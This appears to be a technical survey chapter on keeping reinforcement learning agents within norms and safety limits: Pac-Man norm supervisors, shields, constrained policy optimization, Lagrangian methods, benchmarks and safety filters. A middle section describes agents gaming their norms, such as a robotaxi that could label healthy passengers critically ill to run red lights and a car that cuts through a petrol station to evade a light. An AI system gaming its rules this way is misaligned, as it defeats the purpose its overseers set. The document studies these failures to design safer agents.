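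If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one to find the lesser evil. It assumes that the move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and subtracts the number of rules defeated under this assumption from the number applied. It then selects the move with the highest score.

This also lets the supervisor handle duties that arise after a violation. In one recorded position, an edible ghost was directly to the east and another was around the corner to the north-west, so Pac-Man could end up eating a ghost whether it moved either way or stood still. Neufeld and colleagues then added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Moving now broke two norms and standing still broke only one, so the supervisor recommended standing still. The log would still correctly record a violation.

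The score counts every norm equally, however, so breaking two trivial norms looks worse than breaking one serious norm. Most people would rather break the two trivial ones. Hatschka and colleagues instead give norms levels and weights, so that a serious duty can outrank any number of minor ones, or count exactly as much as three of them. They used their encoding to filter Pac-Man's moves too, with comparable performance.

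### The Pac-Man experiments

The maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that moved at random. Pac-Man earned 10 points for a food pellet, 200 for a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost a point for each move. The table gives the results of 1,000 games played by a policy that had learned to eat ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
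| None (no supervisor) | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, 790 orange |
| Eat no ghosts; never enter a power pellet's cell | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts; stay out of the whole area around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With the vegan norm, the supervisor eliminated about 98% of ghost-eating without reducing the number of wins. The average score fell, mainly because ghosts are worth a lot of points. An initial test of 100 games had shown no violations, and the remaining ones appeared only in a longer test.

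The violation reports show why Pac-Man still ate some ghosts. In nearly all of them, Pac-Man was in a corridor or corner with an edible ghost on each side, and every move, including standing still, could end in eating one. Once in two thousand games, a ghost had trapped Pac-Man in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only positions in which the vegan norm leaves no compliant move.

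I would count these violations against premise 2 rather than premise 4, because "Do not eat ghosts" translates into a set of moves about as well as any norm could. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it does not keep Pac-Man out of places where ghosts can trap it. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a way to plan ahead would be desirable. A shield computed from temporal logic checks for such traps in advance, but it needs a model of how the ghosts move.

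They tried to solve the problem by amending the norms. Ghosts become edible only when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so a norm against entering the power pellets' cells prevents every violation. It also reduced the win rate from 91% to 14%, even though Pac-Man does not need power pellets to win. One cause was that the norm created four more places where a ghost could trap Pac-Man, because it forbade eating a pellet even to avoid losing. The other was that the policy did not take the norm into account, so it kept selecting the blocked move, and its next choice was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived.

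Another violation occurred in an early test with the norm that forbids eating blue ghosts but allows eating the others. Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not edible when Pac-Man chose the move, so no norm forbade the move. But the game made the ghost edible before it processed the collision, and Pac-Man ate it.

Neufeld's later experiment in a much smaller maze compared filtering with training. An agent trained only for points won 68.5% of its games. With the supervisor, it ate no ghosts but won only 46.6%. Without the supervisor, agents punished for each violation during training won 82% but still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Agents with both the punishment training and the supervisor won 86.3% and ate one ghost, in another accident with a power pellet. Neufeld compares the filtered agent to a car that has to turn back at the gate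 of a private road, when it could have planned a permitted route from the start.

### Which norms the methods can express

According to Neufeld, linear temporal logic is ideal for straightforward safety constraints but suits legal and ethical norms less well. Neufeld and colleagues write that it can't represent a duty that depends on the violation of another duty. A temporal formula can state that whenever the car is over the line, it must eventually clear the junction, but a problem arises when this is combined with "never cross on red". Once the car has crossed on red, the combined formula is false whatever happens next, so a shield that enforces it has no basis for ranking clearing the junction above stopping there.

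Neufeld's training method has a similar gap. It punishes every forbidden action equally, so an agent that has failed in its main duty has no incentive to carry out the backup duty instead of doing nothing. The method also treats an agent as fully compliant if it breaks a weaker norm to keep a stronger one. This seems right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but less so for an agent that created the conflict itself.

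Later work covers more kinds of norms. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, still finds that existing methods can accommodate only some systems of norms, and adds a technique that counts violations so that more can be accommodated. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violations, and their case studies cover exceptions, duties with a time limit and duties that follow a violation. Penalties make these norms easier to express because they can be smaller for one violation than for another, while a set can only include or exclude an action. But a penalty in training is a soft constraint, so it does not guarantee compliance.

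### Obeying the rule and defeating its purpose

Suppose a self-driving car's admissible actions exclude crossing a stop line on red. At a junction with a petrol station on the corner, the car could still avoid waiting for the light by turning into the forecourt and leaving on the other road. Every action would be admissible, but most people would say that the car had evaded the rule. A designer could ban this shortcut too, but would have to anticipate it.

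Agents can also exploit a norm's exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, uses the term "norm avoidance" for an agent gaming its norms, much as agents exploit gaps in a reward. The tests in the thesis distinguish cases in which the agent itself makes a norm stop applying from cases in which something external does. They also vary whether the agent had a fully compliant route to its goal. Suppose a robotaxi may cross on red when it carries a critically ill passenger, and its own software decides who is ill. An agent trained to arrive quickly would have an incentive to classify healthy passengers as critically ill.

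In one variant of Neufeld and colleagues' experiments, Pac-Man had to avoid eating ghosts, but once it had eaten one, it could eat as many as it liked for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts, 55 in violation of the norm and 42 with permission. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra reward taught the agent to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is possible, but the agent that was never permitted to eat ghosts ate 43, and the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance. They propose withholding any reward that results from a violation, which seems sensible whether or not their explanation is right.

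The rest of the thesis is about how to decide which norms apply. Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, combines a reinforcement learning agent with several advisers. Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, and supplies arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. For example, "the light is red" supports staying behind the line. "An ambulance is waiting" counters that argument. "The ambulance has its siren off" counters the second argument and so reinstates the norm. The arguments represent exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, in a form people can read.

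The thesis acknowledges that writing the arguments by hand limits how far the approach can scale, so it adds an algorithm that extracts the reasons for and against a norm from data. This saves labour, but the resulting rules may be wrong in the same way as the classifiers that admitted too many risky plans in the air mission study. The agent also learns to comply from the advisers' judgements, and the thesis leaves formal guarantees to future work.

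### Norms about a whole policy

Some norms govern behaviour over time rather than single actions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. Its mission is to finish these tasks quickly. The household also expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast every day except fasting days. The robot can break the rule about most days only through its behaviour over many days, so it does not break the rule if it makes breakfast before the shower one Tuesday.

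Makarova and Abbas therefore place the constraint on the policy. The reward represents the mission, and a formula represents the norm. For example, a formula can require that, with a probability of at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches its goal and avoids a pit on the way. Such a formula is true or false of a policy as a whole, and the two-room example of Heck and colleagues showed that it cannot always be reduced to a set of admissible actions for each state.

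Ordinary policy improvement finds states where a different action would raise the expected reward, changes the policy there, and repeats. Makarova and Abbas build the constraint into each step and prove that the method reaches a local optimum, meaning that the final policy satisfies the norm and no small change that keeps to the norm would improve it. A very different policy might still be better, for example one that requires two changes at once, either of which would break the norm by itself.

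The method suits norms that involve probability or an order in time. It has only been tried on small sample problems, and Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicts between norms. Like a shield's guarantee, the method's guarantee is relative to a model of the environment.

### In defence of written sets

Many norms are simple prohibitions, and the objections above are much weaker for these. For instance, "Do not enter closed airspace" has few terms that are open to interpretation. Exceptions with clear conditions only make the set of admissible actions depend on more variables.

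Premise 4 also does not require the set to match the norm exactly. For a prohibition, it is enough that every action in the set complies. For example, nobody can say precisely how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist, but if 3 m is certainly enough, a filter that always keeps the car at least 3 m away from cyclists satisfies that part of the norm. The wide margin reduces the car's performance, but the designer does not have to resolve the vagueness in the norm.

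People can also read a written set of admissible actions and argue about it, which they can't do with a trained network. When Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor for Pac-Man finds no compliant move, it saves the position and the available moves. From these records, they identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and they wrote a norm to keep it away from them. To let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts, they deleted one rule without changing the policy. If the norm had been part of the reward, they would have had to retrain the agent.

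The strict version of a rule is no longer the safe choice when it conflicts with another duty. A car that must stay 3 m from everything can't move towards the kerb to let an ambulance pass, and increasing the distance to 4 m makes this worse. In such cases somebody has to decide which duty takes priority, and restricting the set of admissible actions further doesn't settle that.

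## Constrained reinforcement learning and limits on average violations

Constrained reinforcement learning, the main alternative to a hard constraint, trains a network to stay within limits on how often something happens. An example is the home care robot's rule that breakfast should follow the shower on most days. Every action stays available, and the agent must learn to keep its violations within the limit.

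The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. For the car at the red light, the cost might be 1 whenever it crosses on red and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. The theory usually discounts both totals, while benchmarks tend to report plain sums per episode.

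The designer sets a budget for violations instead of a penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is easier because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, encountered this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty of 1, the robot ignored the boundary and violated it very often, while with a penalty of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

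### A price on violations

Lagrangian methods find the penalty during training. They treat it as a price, λ, on each unit of cost, and repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Adjust the network to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a small step size.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the step size α is 0.01 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero. If the first policy has an average cost of 65, the multiplier rises to 0.4. If the second has an average cost of 45, it rises to 0.6. After that, a policy with an average cost of 25 would leave the multiplier at 0.6, and one with an average cost of 15 would lower it to 0.5.

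If the policy and the penalty weight both stop changing, the policy must be within its limit, since otherwise the weight would still be rising. But this doesn't guarantee that earlier policies stay within the limit. The weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and by the time it is high enough, the agent may have become too cautious, so the weight falls and the violations return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this oscillation a serious issue. Achiam and colleagues saw a related failure in the circle task. The robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training, and its violations then rose faster than the penalty weight did.

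### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the budget, not just the last one. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change in the network would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change that gives the highest predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below d. The predictions are reliable only near the current policy, so CPO also sets a limit, δ, on how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones.

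They prove that if the method solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one.

The bound is much looser than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. If the new policy adds an average of a tenth of a violating step at even one state, the bound allows an overshoot of 140. But with a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the theorem rules nothing out in this case. Achiam and colleagues also had to approximate the exact update for large networks. The approximation can produce a policy that is over budget, in which case CPO makes an update that only reduces cost.

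In the paper's experiments, CPO did far better than the bound guarantees. It kept the cost close to the limit on every task, and almost exactly there on the two simplest, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

This advantage did not hold up on a broader set of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a collection of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues compared the methods on 18 of these environments, with three training runs on each, and used PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, as the baseline. CPO's final cost exceeded the budget by 59% as much as PPO's did, and the Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded it by only 2.6% as much. But the Lagrangian version also earned just 24% of PPO's reward, compared with 78% for CPO, which suggests that much of its safety came from doing less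 of the task.

### Later methods

Both approaches have had many successors. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) projects each updated policy back towards the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Most recent work tries to stabilize the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the penalty for exceeding the cost limit. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated setting this weight as a control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature. Their PID-Lagrangian method adjusts the weight based on the latest excess, the accumulated excess, and how quickly the cost is changing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this method to train a driving policy.

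The extra terms need tuning. In one task in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing the setting for a single term moved the average cost from 35 to 121. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address another source of instability. For a fixed policy, the exact penalty weight is zero whenever the cost is under the limit and at its maximum whenever the cost is over it, so an exact update makes the weight jump between the two. Their update avoids these jumps, and it met the limit, which applied to the mean cost, in all six of their test settings.

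### What an average permits

The usual budget in these benchmarks is 25 per episode. If each violating step costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, a policy can meet this budget by violating the rule in 25 steps of every episode. It can also commit no violations in 39 episodes and violate the rule at every step of the fortieth, since this also averages 25 per episode. The constraint does not distinguish between these policies. This may be fine for a robot that sometimes brushes against a soft obstacle, but the second policy is unacceptable for a surgical robot.

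Costs can vary widely between episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the Lagrangian version of PPO had a mean cost of 36.1 over 1,200 test episodes of a simulated car task. Nearly four-fifths of the episodes were within the budget, but 13.2% had costs of more than four times the budget.

Ray and colleagues mention that designers can limit the probability of a very costly episode, or the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, instead of the mean cost. These limits rule out many of the policies that have a low mean cost despite rare disasters, but they still allow some violations.

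A budget of zero rules out violations in principle, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if violations have a probability of zero. In practice, the agent has to estimate the average from samples, which may not include rare violations. A zero budget also breaks the basic update of the Lagrange multiplier. Since J_C − 0 is never negative, the multiplier can never fall, and every violation during training makes the agent permanently more cautious.

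### Benchmark results since Safety Gym

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym. It reports results on 20 navigation tasks. PPO without a constraint exceeded the cost budget on all 20, CPO on 12, and the Lagrangian version of PPO on 6. Policies that exceeded the budget did not always perform well. On one task with a simulated racing car, the Lagrangian version's cost was nearly twice the budget, and its reward was slightly below zero.

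Ji and colleagues found that the PID version oscillated less during training, but it still exceeded the budget on 11 of the 20 tasks. A steadier penalty weight evidently does not ensure that the final policy is within budget.

More recent results are better. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster simulator, which let them train each method for 500 million steps and repeat each experiment ten times. They used eight tasks at three difficulty levels (24 combinations) and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25.

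| Method | Safe combinations (of 24) | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 2 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |

FOCOPS, like CPO, limits how far each update can move the policy, and P3O raises a penalty for as long as the agent's average violations exceed the limit. The fixed penalty was 1, so other values might have worked better.

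The counts make some of the failures look worse than they were. At the middle level of difficulty, the PID version failed on four tasks, but its average costs on them were between 25.2 and 26.5. A method that steers towards a budget of 25 will often end up slightly above it. The counts can also make a method look better than it was. At the hardest level of a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk with certain feet off the ground, the Lagrangian version had a cost of only 1.4, but its reward was zero.

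Training can also violate a constraint that the final policy satisfies. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods during training on the easiest level. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's walking speed, all four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it along the way. P3O's overshoot, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they would have been real.

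Results also vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random events. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds and calculated how precise the average score would be with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% above and below the mean with three seeds and about 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended around 30% with 20 seeds. On two tasks, three seeds happened to produce similar scores, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The difference between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym is an average over 18 environments and is probably large enough to hold despite this variation, but a ranking on any single task with three seeds is not very reliable.

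### Limits at every step

State-wise constraints limit the cost of each step instead of the total. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the problem as finding the best policy whose cost stays within a hard limit at every step. A filter with the right model would enforce the same limit, but here the network has to learn to stay within it.

An episode can contain thousands of steps, and a separate constraint for each would be unmanageable. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the highest cost in the episode instead. It tracks the highest cost so far and records how much each step raises it. If the costs are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. They add up to 0.5, the maximum, so a method that limits sums, such as CPO, can also limit the maximum.

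The guarantee applies only to the expected maximum, so violations can still occur in deployment, as the paper acknowledges. If a collision costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, an expected maximum of 0.01 means one episode in a hundred contains a collision on average. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) goes further and limits the maximum in each run with high probability.

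Another option is to train a second network to set a separate penalty weight for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this network can wrongly assign high weights to safe states near a hazard. The paper proposes a more stable way to train it.

*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines a state-wise constraint with a safety filter. The filter corrects every unsafe action during training, so the agent never experiences a violation it could learn from. The method instead penalizes the network with an "imaginary cost", which measures how much more dangerous the next state would have been without the correction. If the car is 25 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, a proposed action of +2 would leave it 4 m short of the distance it needs to stop. The filter reduces the action to +0.81,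 which leaves no shortfall, so the imaginary cost is 4. A proposed action of −1 needs no correction, so its imaginary cost is 0.

Sun and colleagues prove that a policy with no imaginary cost anywhere along its path would also be safe without the filter, since the filter would never have intervened. In tests on simulated robots avoiding hazards and pillars, the trained policies had an average cost close to zero without the filter.

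The guarantee assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic, that the training simulator matches reality exactly, that the time between decisions is close to zero, and that only one obstacle at a time can pose a danger. The proof also requires the imaginary cost to be zero on every path, but training can only bring it to zero on average. Sun and colleagues leave that gap for future work.

### The case for learning the limit

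Most constrained reinforcement learning needs much less than this. A Lagrangian method needs only a signal when a violation happens, not equations of motion or a control-invariant set. For the robot arm with the bag of sweets, a camera that detects spills would be enough. But the agent has to spill a lot of sweets before it learns not to. Engineers usually avoid this by training in a simulator, which is itself a model of the world and can be wrong.

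Budgets also suit norms that tolerate some violations. In the two-room example, a budget of 0.5 on the risk of death permits exactly the compliant policies, which the shields of Heck and colleagues could not do. Costs can also be graded. In one of the walking tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, stepping on the edge of a hazard incurs a lower cost than landing in the middle.

The strongest argument for constrained training is probably that it changes the network itself, so the agent can plan around forbidden actions from the start. Tomilin and colleagues show an episode in which an agent without a constraint drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with a budget went around most of the hazards and still reached 31. However, Oh and colleagues report that filtered training can match or beat constrained methods on reward with far fewer violations during training.

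Ray and colleagues make a related argument for keeping costs separate from rewards. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, so the same cost function can serve for many tasks. They also discuss the objection that a badly designed cost function would only move the problem from the reward to the constraint. This is the same problem as in premise 4, and learning the limit does not avoid it.

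### Whether the learned limit holds in new environments

An expected cost can rise when the mix of conditions changes, as can a failure rate estimated from sampled starting states. Suppose a car runs a red light on every trip in the rain but never on a dry road. If 1% of its training trips are in the rain, it runs a red light on 1% of trips and satisfies a limit of 0.01. In a city where 30% of trips are in the rain, that rate rises to 30%. Continued training could correct this by raising the penalty for violations, but only after the car had run more red lights.

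The standard benchmarks test only a mild form of this shift. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. But all the layouts come from the same distribution, and Ray and colleagues did not set any aside for testing. Tomilin and colleagues likewise scored their agents on the training tasks.

Some older evidence suggests that learned caution can carry over to new tasks. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a network on one set of tasks to predict which actions would lead to failure, then used it to restrict the agent while it learned new tasks. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, this led to substantially fewer falls, drops and other incidents than earlier methods. Because the agents continued to train on the new tasks, the experiment shows that a learned limit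 can make further learning safer. It does not show that a policy will stay within its violation budget in a new setting after training ends.

The transfer experiments of Tomilin and colleagues are less encouraging. They first trained agents without a constraint, then continued training them on the same task with one. On a robot-arm task, every method they tried except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit after a further 250 million steps, so most of the methods could not undo what the network had already learned.

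## What a network learns when its actions are corrected

When a network trains behind a working safety filter, no violations occur during training. If the network proposes an inadmissible action, the filter executes a different one, and the network receives only the reward for that replacement. Training can therefore fail to discourage inadmissible proposals, and it can also fail to find the best admissible action.

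### Many proposals, one reward

The car is 25 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, so the largest admissible acceleration is about 0.81 m/s². A filter that uses projection changes every proposal between 0.81 and 2 m/s² to 0.81. Proposals of 0.9 and 2 therefore produce the same motion and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Aliasing does not reduce the reward if 0.81 is the best acceleration. But suppose the reward includes passenger comfort, and the best acceleration is 0 because speeding up now means braking hard a second later. If the network proposes 1.5, its action is corrected to 0.81. Proposals of 1.4 and 1.6 are also corrected to 0.81 and earn the same reward, so the network cannot learn from small changes that a much lower proposal would be better.

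If the network has several outputs, it loses only some of the information. Suppose it also chooses a steering angle, and the filter limits only the acceleration. Different steering angles still lead to different rewards, so the network can keep learning to steer. Markgraf and colleagues prove more generally that projection onto a convex set sends all the inadmissible proposals that lie straight out from a point on the set's edge to that point. At a corner, where several limits meet, it sends a whole wedge of proposals to the same point.

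### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return. Training changes the actor's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns a value q for each proposal a. With θ standing for the actor's weights, the update depends on the product

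∂q/∂a · ∂a/∂θ.

An accurate critic gives every proposal from 0.81 to 2 the same value, so ∂q/∂a is zero there and the actor does not change.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic values only the executed action, ã, and training traces the effect of the weights through the projection:

∂q/∂ã · ∂ã/∂a · ∂a/∂θ.

The critic can now correctly indicate that accelerating at less than 0.81 would be better. But the middle factor is zero, because slightly changing a proposal of 1.5 does not change the executed action. With steering included, this factor is a 2-by-2 matrix, called a Jacobian, with a 1 for steering and zeros elsewhere. It is rank-deficient, which here means it passes on information about steering but none about acceleration.

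Aliasing tends to be more harmful when the filter is part of the policy, because the zero in the Jacobian is exact. A critic's estimate is approximate and so rarely perfectly flat, and the remaining slope may happen to point the actor back towards the admissible set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore suggest that an imperfect critic can be an advantage.

For some algorithms, the choice makes no difference. The formulas above apply to policies that output a single action, such as those trained with TD3. Another algorithm, A2C, draws each proposal at random and uses a critic that estimates only the value of states. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C makes identical updates in both designs if it starts from the same weights. Random draws also make a network less likely to get stuck because of aliasing, since a network that usually proposes 1.5 will occasionally propose 0.5 and receive a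 higher reward.

### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w(a − ã)², where w is a weight the designer picks. If w is 1, the car loses 1.42 points for proposing 2, 0.04 for proposing 1, and none for proposing 0.81. The imaginary cost of Sun and colleagues is similar, but it measures how much more dangerous the next state would have been.

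When the filter is part of the environment, engineers subtract the penalty from the reward. The critic's value estimates then include future penalties, so the agent can learn to avoid situations in which the filter would intervene. But the agent may also give up some of the original reward to avoid corrections.

A reward penalty does not solve the problem when the filter is part of the policy, because the critic's information must still pass through the rank-deficient Jacobian. Engineers instead add the penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the car example, the added loss lowers a proposal of 1.5 until it reaches 0.81, then has no further effect. It does not account for later corrections and cannot move the proposal into the interior of the set.

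Markgraf and colleagues propose a third remedy, the penalty critic, which is an additional critic that estimates the total future penalty after a given proposal. Its information reaches the actor without passing through the projection, so it can move proposals past the edge into the interior.

### Results on four tasks

They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a simulated quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump, and trained each version seven times. The table gives the average return with TD3, where values closer to zero are better, and the average number of corrections in brackets. For each remedy, it shows the results from whichever of four penalty weights gave the highest return, which makes the remedies look slightly better than they are.

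| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With added loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −8.1 (1) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

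Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, it did at least as well as the penalised environment design on every task, according to Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests. However, training took roughly 4 to 12 times as long, because each update required differentiating through the projection.

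The penalty critic did better than the added loss on tasks where good performance and safety mostly coincide, such as balancing. In the obstacle task, the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, so the best admissible action is usually on the edge of the admissible set, and the added loss is enough to reach that edge.

A high return did not always mean few corrections. On the quadrotor, the added loss improved the return from −66.3 to −49.3, yet the filter still made 193 corrections per episode, which seems to be nearly every step. In the building task, a larger weight on the reward penalty than the one in the table eliminated corrections, but the return fell to −23.1.

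A2C's results depended even more on the remedy. Its average return on the pendulum was −177 without a penalty, −25 with the best reward penalty and −7 with the best added loss. But in the obstacle task, the largest reward penalty lowered A2C's return from −19 to −56 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce corrections. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble in this task to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance, and to A2C already doing well there without a remedy.

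### Comparing masking, replacement and projection

Projection may not be the best option for learning. Krasowski and colleagues compared it with masking and replacement on a pendulum and a quadrotor, using five training algorithms and ten runs of each. Their replacement method executed a random admissible action whenever the network proposed an inadmissible one.

All three methods prevented every violation, while the unfiltered agents still committed some after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection.

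Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection has a practical disadvantage because it moves proposals to the edge of the admissible set, which often leaves few admissible actions at the next step. The car, for example, must brake fully after accelerating at 0.81. A network that makes several inadmissible proposals in a row can have almost no choice left. Small rounding errors can also leave the projection without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or predictive filter.

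I would not generalise this ranking too far, because both tasks involve keeping a machine near a safe resting point, where a random admissible action probably does less damage than it would on a motorway.

They also compared three ways of recording a corrected action in the training data. Suppose the car proposes an action of 2, the filter executes 0.81 and the reward is 5. The data can record that 2 earned 5, that 0.81 earned 5, or that 2 earned 5 minus a penalty. The penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, and agents trained with it outperformed the average unfiltered agent. A constant penalty for each intervention was enough.

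Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. A random replacement can be very different from anything the network would have chosen, and some algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data.

Masking is simple for a list of actions but harder for continuous ones. Krasowski and colleagues tried rescaling the network's whole output range to fit the admissible range. This avoids aliasing, because different proposals always lead to different actions. But their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car's full range, −4 to 2, is centred on −1, and the largest admissible range with that centre is −2.81 to 0.81. The car could then no longer brake at full strength, which it may need to do a second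 later. The method did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

### Whether a filter lowers the best achievable reward

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent behind a perfect filter can become as good as one that learned the rule directly. A perfect filter intervenes only when necessary to keep the agent in the largest control-invariant set.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in this set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It then establishes three things:

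1. The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever it proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges behind the filter, provided that its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
3. If the agent's return behind the filter is within ε of the best possible, its executed behaviour is within ε of the best policy that never breaks the rule.

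The main step of the proof compares two agents. One acts through the filter and looks for the best proposal between −4 and 2, which the filter turns into an acceleration between −4 and 0.81. The other can choose only admissible actions, so it looks for the best acceleration between −4 and 0.81. Both searches have the same maximum. This is true in every state, so the best achievable return is the same too.

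The argument holds however the filter corrects inadmissible proposals, so it applies to replacement as well as projection. It also implies that an agent with an overly cautious filter can still match the best policy within the smaller set, but that policy may be much worse. The car that always allows for wet brakes has to slow down on dry roads, however well it learns.

The theorem does not show that training will be fast or that a particular neural network will find the best policy. On the pendulum, for example, A2C achieved a return of −177 without the added loss and −7 with it, behind the same filter. Aliasing leaves the best achievable return unchanged, but it can make it much harder to find a policy that achieves that return.

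### Tests in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car on two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They ran each method with five random seeds.

The car's observations had 72 and 40 dimensions, too many for exact reachability analysis, so the researchers first trained a fallback policy and an approximate safety value with reinforcement learning. They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter relies on the learned value to determine whether a proposal is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the proposal only if the car safely slows to a near stop.

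The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, because the learned value was sometimes wrong, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were CPO and SAC, a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and SAC had the most on the circle task.

The filtered agents also earned at least as much reward. On the goal task, CPO caught up after much more training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most, and CPO stayed below it even after converging. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting time on unsafe attempts, since driving fast near the circle often leads towards the wall.

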